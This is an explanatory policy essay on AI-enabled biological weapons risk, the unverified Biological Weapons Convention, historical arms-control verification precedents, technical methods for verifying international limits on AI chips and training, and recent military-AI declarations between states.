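According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024, and now do up to 60 per cent better. But answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. The largest public test of this difference is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

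In a randomised trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no benefit from AI on this measure.

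This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Completion was higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

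The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they used models from mid-2025, which companies have since improved on, and people with more training might have benefited more from the models.

Whether this result still holds depends on why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, which suggests that they needed to see the physical steps done. But a later analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to the Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models can't do much about a lack of manual skill, but they should give fewer wrong answers, so the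 result is already out of date if bad advice was the main problem.

AI companies treat the danger as real. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both put stricter biological safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote to Congress that there was a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode" (Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*). They did not claim to have measured this erosion. They asked Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. That duty would fall on another industry, though several DNA companies also signed the letter.

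The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* goes further, arguing that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance and that AI shortens work that used to take years of expertise and costly laboratories. This may well be true for trained people using 2026 models. But it is an expert judgement, and the trial shows that strong scores on biology questions may not carry over to the laboratory.

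### State programmes and terrorists

States can run biological weapons programmes without AI by hiring trained biologists and building laboratories, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2025 the US State Department said that nobody had verified that China dismantled its Cold War programme, according to The Washington Times (2025). AI might make a state programme faster or more inventive. But states have reasons to hold back, since a disease could spread to their own people and the victim could retaliate.

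Terrorists have fewer such reasons but also much less skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. AI may help a group like that more than the complete beginners in the trial, because the group can carry out good advice and notice some bad advice.

RAND (2026) recommends different defences against different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone person with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can get round such barriers, so defenders have to make an attack harder to carry out or increase the chance of catching whoever is responsible.

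Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, says AI is lowering motivational barriers as well as technical ones. More people may try if they believe AI will help them. If twice as many groups tried and each was 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be 2.8 times as many successes, and most of the increase would come from the extra attempts.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention lacks verification

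The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or making biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States refused to support it in 2001. The difficulty was technical as well as political. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and processes can make medicines or weapons, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

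It was therefore a surprise when President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant, and Responsible Statecraft took this as a sign that the two countries could keep such matters separate from the war in Ukraine.

Little has come of it. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the Convention's meetings that December, but it held a lunchtime event. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed questions such as "What exactly is AI?". Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published in The Trench by an observer with 29 years' experience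 of these meetings, notes that DiNanno came to verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

AI could help to sort evidence of weapons work, but it can't give inspectors access to laboratories. Suppose software examined the public records of 10,000 laboratories, five of which were hiding weapons work. If it flagged four of the five and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, about 100 of the 104 flagged laboratories would be innocent. Somebody would then have to visit them to find out which were which, and the Convention gives nobody the right to make routine inspections.

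The wider talks have moved further than the American proposal. A working group on strengthening the Convention failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)), and Russia blocked the agenda of the meeting that followed. By August 2026 delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of a list of possible topics for future talks on verification (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). That list would only start a discussion of verification. States still disagree about how far they may restrict exports of biological materials and technology (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)).

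The group's one remaining session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The next review conference is in 2027.

If someone used a biological weapon, the UN secretary-general could send investigators under a separate mechanism. Its rules date from 1990, and in October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other states asked for a review (Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026)). New rules could strengthen deterrence if they made investigations faster and more credible, or weaken it if they made investigations easier to obstruct.

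### Whether rivals share an interest

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states, even fierce rivals, want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists. This is convincing for biological terrorism, because an outbreak could cross any border. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named terrorist use as a risk in September 2026 and called for a binding protocol with effective verification (Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*). In the same message he questioned the military biological activity of unnamed states abroad, so the shared fear has not produced much trust.

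Screening DNA orders is one way countries could act on the shared interest. A buyer needs only one seller who doesn't check, so a country's own rules protect it fully only if other countries have them too. Suppose screening costs each of two countries 1, and each gains 3 if both screen but nothing if only one does. A country should then screen if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. This is an assurance game, in which neither country gains by failing to screen when the other does. RAND also finds that several of its proposed safeguards become less effective if the United States acts alone.

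In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to start addressing AI and biological weapons. A few weeks earlier, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had dismissed calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality". His pessimism is easier to justify for a promise not to use AI in a state's own weapons programme than for common rules for DNA sellers or warnings about suspicious groups. The promise would be at least as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention. The rules and warnings require much less trust, because a government that neglected them would also endanger its own people.

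States' interests diverge more over open-weight models. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which gain users abroad by publishing them, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. A limit on publication would therefore hurt China more, and Beijing might suspect that the United States was using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Limiting the spread of drones is harder still, because exporters earn money and influence from selling them, and some states arm groups deliberately, as Iran has armed the Houthis.

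## Whether limits could be checked, and how earlier limits fared

Rivals that share an interest in a limit still need a way to check that the other side is keeping it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states seldom allow inspections, even when they have no cheating to hide, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker.

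Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and their starkest example is Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, so in principle it could have proved this and avoided the American invasion of 2003. But the office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors who toured his palaces could have learned how to get past his guards, so he obstructed them, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

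### How much inspection a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs a minimum of openness and can survive only up to a maximum. Let R be what a state gains from the deal compared with having none, and G what a forbidden weapon would bring it on the same comparison. Let k be the cost of working on the weapon in secret for one period, λ the chance that the work succeeds in that period, and d the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. Success always becomes known and ends the deal. If the state cares about the next period as much as this one, it keeps the deal as long as

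[λ + d(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the illustrative values R = 10, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the rival has to detect at least a third of attempts if the weapon is worth 50, and 89 per cent if it is worth 100.

The maximum level of inspection protects the state being inspected. Suppose inspections that detected more than 60 per cent of attempts to cheat would expose so many weaknesses that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The two states could then limit the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 100. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections exposed no weaknesses, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open everything to inspectors.

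A limit needs better detection when secret work is likely to succeed quickly or would greatly change the balance of power. Both would be true of AI that could bring a decisive advantage within months, so limits on it would need detection that is nearly perfect and as fast as the repeated game required. Coe and Vaynman also infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to check than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a rival that has a hundred of its own. By the same reasoning, a cap that left both sides with capable AI would need less inspection than a complete halt.

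### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike. Inspections also expose more information that should stay secret when the same technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos, which satellites can count | Warships, which rivals can watch from outside |
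| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel plants, where states accept intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons, on which states have no verified limits |

Nuclear fuel plants show that states can agree to limit a technology that also has civilian uses. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Civilian uses caused more difficulty in the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The United States refused, and it later judged that inspections would reveal too much about its other satellites.

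Like anti-satellite weapons, most military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian technology, since armed forces and civilians often use the same models. An inspector who examined a model might also learn much about its owner's other uses of AI. War on the Rocks likewise predicts that AI arms control will suffer because cheating is hard to detect and states are reluctant to disclose their capabilities. But AI also needs physical chips and data centres. Large data centres are few enough to count, like nuclear plants, although they hold more commercial secrets.

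### Limits on battleships, germs and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. It allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage, Japan three-fifths as much, and France and Italy about a third each. The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty accepted that a rival might hide a small excess in tonnage but expected to hear of a large one.

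The treaty and its successor held back battleship building until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them. Meanwhile the powers competed in cruisers and aircraft. They could not agree on limits for air forces because factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. Britain opposed inspectors partly because they would have discovered how few war supplies it had, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

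Very large data centres, like battleships, are slow to build and hard to hide. Their use is harder to check, though, because a battleship's purpose was obvious and nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. Tonnage also remained a fair measure of a ship's power for years, but a count of chips would become outdated sooner because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same hardware. If states limited only the largest clusters, they would probably compete harder in whatever the limit didn't cover.

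The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail without checks. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected violations but had little proof until 1989, when the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

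States could cheat on an unchecked promise not to train certain models in the same way, behind a civilian front. The case does not show that every state would cheat, since most parties to the Convention are not known to have built biological weapons. Training a frontier model would also be harder to hide than a laboratory, because it takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

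In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and to accept inspectors. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but American officials then decided they could not accept their own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors might learn about US stealth and radar technology.

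The negotiators eased the trade-off by narrowing what inspectors had to determine. Each side could permanently monitor only one of the other's missile plants. A sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar device for distinguishing the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

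Politics mattered as well as engineering. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but not dangerous. Vaynman argues in a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years before the treaty.

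Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

The INF inspections are the most useful of these precedents for AI because they let inspectors confirm one fact without revealing others. But that fact was physical, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

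### Agreements on conduct and communication

American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some ships collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim weapons at passing ships in mock attacks, and to give warning of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit the number of ships. Compliance was easy to check because a crew can see when another ship points its guns at it. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Relations were already improving when the agreement began, so it may not be the only reason for the decline in encounters.

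Similar rules could limit how close drones may come to a rival's ships or aircraft, whatever software the drones run. The rules would not help states determine whether a person or a program had caused a violation. Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would address that problem by having states describe their systems to each other, which the navies of 1972 did not have to do.

The 1963 hotline gave Washington and Moscow a direct way to exchange messages in a crisis, with nothing to verify. War on the Rocks reports that the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging information, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about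 interference in the American election.

Rivals can therefore add a new subject, such as AI accidents, to a channel they already use. But a channel cannot show whether a message is true or make anyone reply. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

### What could be checked in AI

The methods in this table run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

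| What a limit covers | How to check it | Does it exist today? | What remains to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and accidents | Observation and notification | Yes | A shared definition of an incident, and prompt reports from companies |
| Secret projects | Intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews | Largely | Protection for whistleblowers and access to staff |
| The location of chips | Registers, inspections and remote location checks | Inspections could begin now | A full register, and chips that can't fake their location |
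| The use of chips | Records, sensors, limits on connections and secure processors | Mostly not | Hardware that both sides trust, tested against skilled attackers |
| The properties of a model | Tests inside protected hardware | In basic form | Stronger security and better tests |
| A person's role in a decision | Physical features and records of orders | Only for a few physical features | Proof of what the software in a weapon does |

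A state can often observe a rival's conduct directly, for example when a drone enters a forbidden zone. But observation comes after the damage, and it fails when the victim can't trace an act, as with many cyberattacks. Notification can reveal accidents that nobody else saw, but it relies on the state reporting them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no verification.

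Secret projects are harder to check, but people can reveal almost any kind of violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate layers of checking, including whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These three methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff and practised liars.

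The Soviet biological programme gives little reason to expect a defector to expose a secret AI project. If the programme employed 30,000 people and lost one well-placed defector in 15 years, an AI project with 1,000 staff would, at the same rate, have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of losing one each year. The actual chance may be much higher, because AI researchers travel and change jobs more freely than Soviet weapons scientists did.

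Checking limits on research would rely heavily on people, because an idea for a better algorithm leaves much less physical evidence than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 candidate methods, covering covert projects, known high-risk organisations, declared chips and the spread of the technology. The ranking is based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so it is a guide to what researchers should test first.

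### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips from the factory and relying less on searches for secret data centres. The supply chain is easier to monitor because few companies can make the best chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These inspections could start immediately, but only if governments let the inspectors in.

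Remote checks would be less intrusive. A chip would answer signed messages from computers at known places, and the delay would show the farthest away it could be. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the sender, because the message and reply can't travel faster than light. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

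*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments and companies could introduce in about a year. The checks cover where exported chips are, whether their users are legitimate and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose. Avellar and Grunewald designed them for American export controls but think they could also help monitor international agreements. China might accept such monitoring more readily if the same checks applied to chips in the United States.

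Tracking would miss chips that a state had smuggled or made in secret, so verifiers would still have to look for hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, as large enough for outsiders to detect. Such a site would draw roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of open sources, which shows that outsiders can detect a site that large but does not establish the smallest site they could find. No one has studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

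*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme form of concealment, a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster is technically feasible, but the hardware for large training runs needs frequent repairs, which are very hard to do under water. Small underwater microphones and drones could help to find the site. A cluster in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and its owner could pass off the construction as mining.

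Splitting the work among several sites may be a better way to cheat than hiding it in an unusual place. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 chips, and each site would be half the size that *How to Catch a GPU* treats as detectable. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting the work to dividing a payment so that each part stays below the amount banks must report. It also likens a chip register to the accounts of uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors keep. Negotiators would have to keep revising the thresholds as algorithms improved.

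### Checking what the chips do

Once verifiers know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owners are doing with them. The most general method is compute accounting. Each data centre records its work, and verifiers rerun samples of that work and check that the recorded total matches the capacity of the chips. Any compute they cannot account for has to be too little for a forbidden training run.

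That standard would be hard to meet in a large country. Two million chips provide about 17.5 billion chip-hours a year. If verifiers accounted for 98 per cent, about 350 million would remain, while a run on 100,000 chips for 90 days takes only 216 million. Even a 2 per cent gap could therefore hide such a run, if the owner could bring the missing hours together in a usable form. Rerunning work also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, and none exists.

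Sensors could check the records by measuring electricity use, and taps could copy the traffic between chips. A skilled cheat might make forbidden work resemble permitted work, so Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, leaving enough capacity for a chatbot's answers but not for the parameter updates that chips must exchange to train a model together. An answer takes a few thousand bytes, while updates to a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take two trillion bytes.

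*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such limits in a draft treaty and cites the round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites as a precedent. The limits would need little new technology, though inspectors would have to check for hidden cables. They would become less effective if developers learned to compress the updates. Some newer training methods also use much of their computing power to generate answers, which makes permitted and forbidden work harder to tell apart.

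Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would use a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case to monitor an AI chip. The processor would report whether the chip had complied with an agreed rule, without revealing the model or data, and could also block forbidden computations. It would serve much the same purpose as the INF sensor.

Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Suspicion would be reasonable, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each bloc make its own processor and that the chip work only when both processors agree. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor. They would still need a case that neither could secretly open, perhaps made by putting one bloc's case inside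 the other's.

Joint design may require more trust than rivals have. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Factories would be another weak point. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and an over 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. A state training a large model in secret would need thousands of compromised devices, so it would probably get caught. But a thief might need only one to copy a powerful model, and sampling would almost never find it.

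In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of a checking device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. A year later Baker and colleagues judged that, until substantial progress was made, rivals could probably circumvent checks both on chips and beside them. They object more to the lack of testing than to any single method, and they recommend pilot projects and paying people to try to break the systems. Until most of the powerful chips had such devices, inspectors would have to keep track of those without them.

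States may also want to test a model directly, such as to see how much it could help with a cyberattack. Some chips already have protected areas that can run agreed tests without showing either side the other's secrets. But the protections on existing chips may not withstand a determined state, and the model's owner might present a safer model than the one it uses. Even a perfect check would show only that the model passed the test, and Baker and colleagues note that somebody would still have to work out whether passing makes the world safer.

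### Checking that a person decides

A state can change a person's role in operating a weapon without changing anything an inspector can see. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may be physically identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step after the inspectors leave. Schelling found the same problem with limits on early-warning systems.

Some rules could instead be based on physical features. A drone with no radio link can't receive an operator's approval once it is in flight, and a nuclear-armed drone has no crew aboard to refuse an order. A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles should therefore be easier to check than a rule about who decides to launch them, although it would not cover automation in the command centre.

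Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of a weapon's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check whether it still matched at a later visit. This would keep the program itself secret, but a state could rig the weapon to show the old fingerprint while running new software. Sealed records of each human order might help investigators after an incident. But even an operator who approved a strike every ten seconds would leave complete records, because they would show only that someone had pressed a button, not whether that person understood the target or had time to refuse.

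Digital fingerprints and secure records are common in civilian computing. Rivals using them to check each other would need trusted hardware inside weapons whose workings each side wants to hide. Nuclear command is even more secret, which supports Lin's doubt that anyone could verify an agreement on nuclear AI.

### After a violation

Detecting a violation deters cheating only if a response follows. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty's later history partly supports this. American officials dated Russia's first suspect tests to about 2008, but the United States didn't accuse Russia of a violation until 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Uncertainty about the evidence may explain part of the delay. Publishing evidence can also reveal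 how a government obtained it.

Research on AI verification has mostly dealt only with detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what response would deter violations. If a response took several years, the AI limit could stop being useful before then. States could agree in advance on modest responses to suspicious findings, such as an extra inspection within days or the suspension of a matching limit, so that a government would not have to choose between ignoring a violation and abandoning the whole agreement.

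## What states have agreed about military AI, and what it binds them to

Since 2022 states have made about ten agreements and declarations on military AI. None is a treaty or provides for inspections, and there is no public evidence that any of them led an armed force to give up a weapon or change how it uses one. They differ in who joined, what the parties promised and whether the promises are in writing.

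| Commitment | Parties | What they undertook | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on nuclear weapons, 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Keep people in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear use | Written statement of policy |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States and more than 50 others | Test and audit military AI, and use it lawfully | Written, not binding |
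| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States, China | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Separate written summaries |
| *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | Use military AI responsibly | Written, not binding |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Discuss risks and communicate about AI incidents | Separate written summaries |
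| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | Keep people involved in military decisions that use AI | Unwritten, and described mainly by one side |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | 128 states | Spend two years drawing up an instrument on autonomous weapons | Written, but sets no limit on weapons |

International humanitarian law, the law of war, does bind armed forces and is older than all of these. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It also applies to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but states have not agreed on any rules specifically for them.

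### Human control of nuclear weapons

France, Britain and the United States made the first of these promises in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. Lin objected that, even with a human "in the loop", software could prepare everything the president relies on. The 2022 wording at least covers that danger, though the three governments did not explain how much of the work people would do.

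Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement when they met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement does not cover the information behind that decision. An official Chinese summary made the same point about human control, so both governments are on record, but they signed no joint text. Nuclear talks between them had already stalled, and it was unclear whether anything would follow.

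Neither state had to stop doing anything to keep this promise, since nobody is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear war. The promise could still make a later change of policy more embarrassing, but this benefit is modest and depends on outsiders finding out about the change.

The UN General Assembly tried to turn such promises into a general rule in December 2025. It adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine votes against included France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, but not China.

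The three Western powers therefore opposed a text close to their own promise of 2022. This does not prove that they meant to abandon that promise, since they may have objected to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons or to the Assembly making demands about their command systems. But the vote suggests that they want to decide for themselves what human control means. The resolution would not have bound them even if they had voted for it, because the Assembly can only recommend such measures.

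In October 2026, India took a position similar to the one in the nuclear powers' statements. Its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He called this a principle that India espouses and offered no way for others to check that India follows it.

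The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended in May, was the natural place to bring these statements together. It failed to reach consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes, and was the third in a row to do so. The treaty's members therefore agreed on no conclusions about AI or anything else.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

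In February 2023 the Biden administration tried to set standards for military AI as a whole by launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. The states that joined include Britain, Canada, all the EU states, Japan, South Korea and Turkey (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*), but not China or Russia.

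States that endorse the declaration agree that their use of military AI should comply with international law and that their own defence staff should be able to audit how developers built each system, so the only check is internal. The first version also included the nuclear promise of 2022, but the United States dropped it from the revised version, which probably made it easier for more states to join.

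Such a declaration only weakly binds later governments, even in the United States. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum called for removing obstacles to deployment, including those in testing. A country can remove these obstacles and still claim to test its systems responsibly, because the declaration sets no minimum amount of testing.

Biden's officials had launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted. These summits are open to many more states than the declaration attracted, including China. Their closing documents are also voluntary, and support for them among the leading powers has declined:

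- At The Hague in 2023, about 60 states supported a general call to action, including both the United States and China.
- In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states supported a more detailed "blueprint", including the United States but not China.
- In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed *Pathways to Action*, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Grantland and colleagues interpret the American refusal in 2026 as a move away from multilateral agreements, citing the Trump administration's complaint that too many international efforts on AI promote "burdensome" regulations. That does not explain why so many other states did not sign. Some may have found general principles easier to support than specific steps, and others may have seen little point in signing without the two leading powers.

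Votes at the United Nations show the same change in American policy. In 2024 a committee of the General Assembly approved its first resolution on military AI in general, which encouraged voluntary cooperation and asked the secretary-general for a report. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva, with the United States now among the opponents. The resolution put no limit on what the United States could build. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the 2025 resolutions as attempts to understand the consequences of military AI.

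### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

As the United States withdrew from these wider efforts, it also opened talks with China. Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent told reporters that they also wanted a shared view of common goals and threats, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

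Trump lowered expectations before he met Xi at the White House on 24 September. He posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that this was China's position too, and added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Xi listed AI first among the subjects for the two countries to discuss and said they should make sure it was always under human control.

The two governments then published different accounts, both quoted in War on the Rocks. The American account emphasized new arrangements, announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account emphasized the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", and said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse. Both accounts mention exchanging views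 on risks and benefits. Each government can say that it kept to its own account even if the channel is never used.

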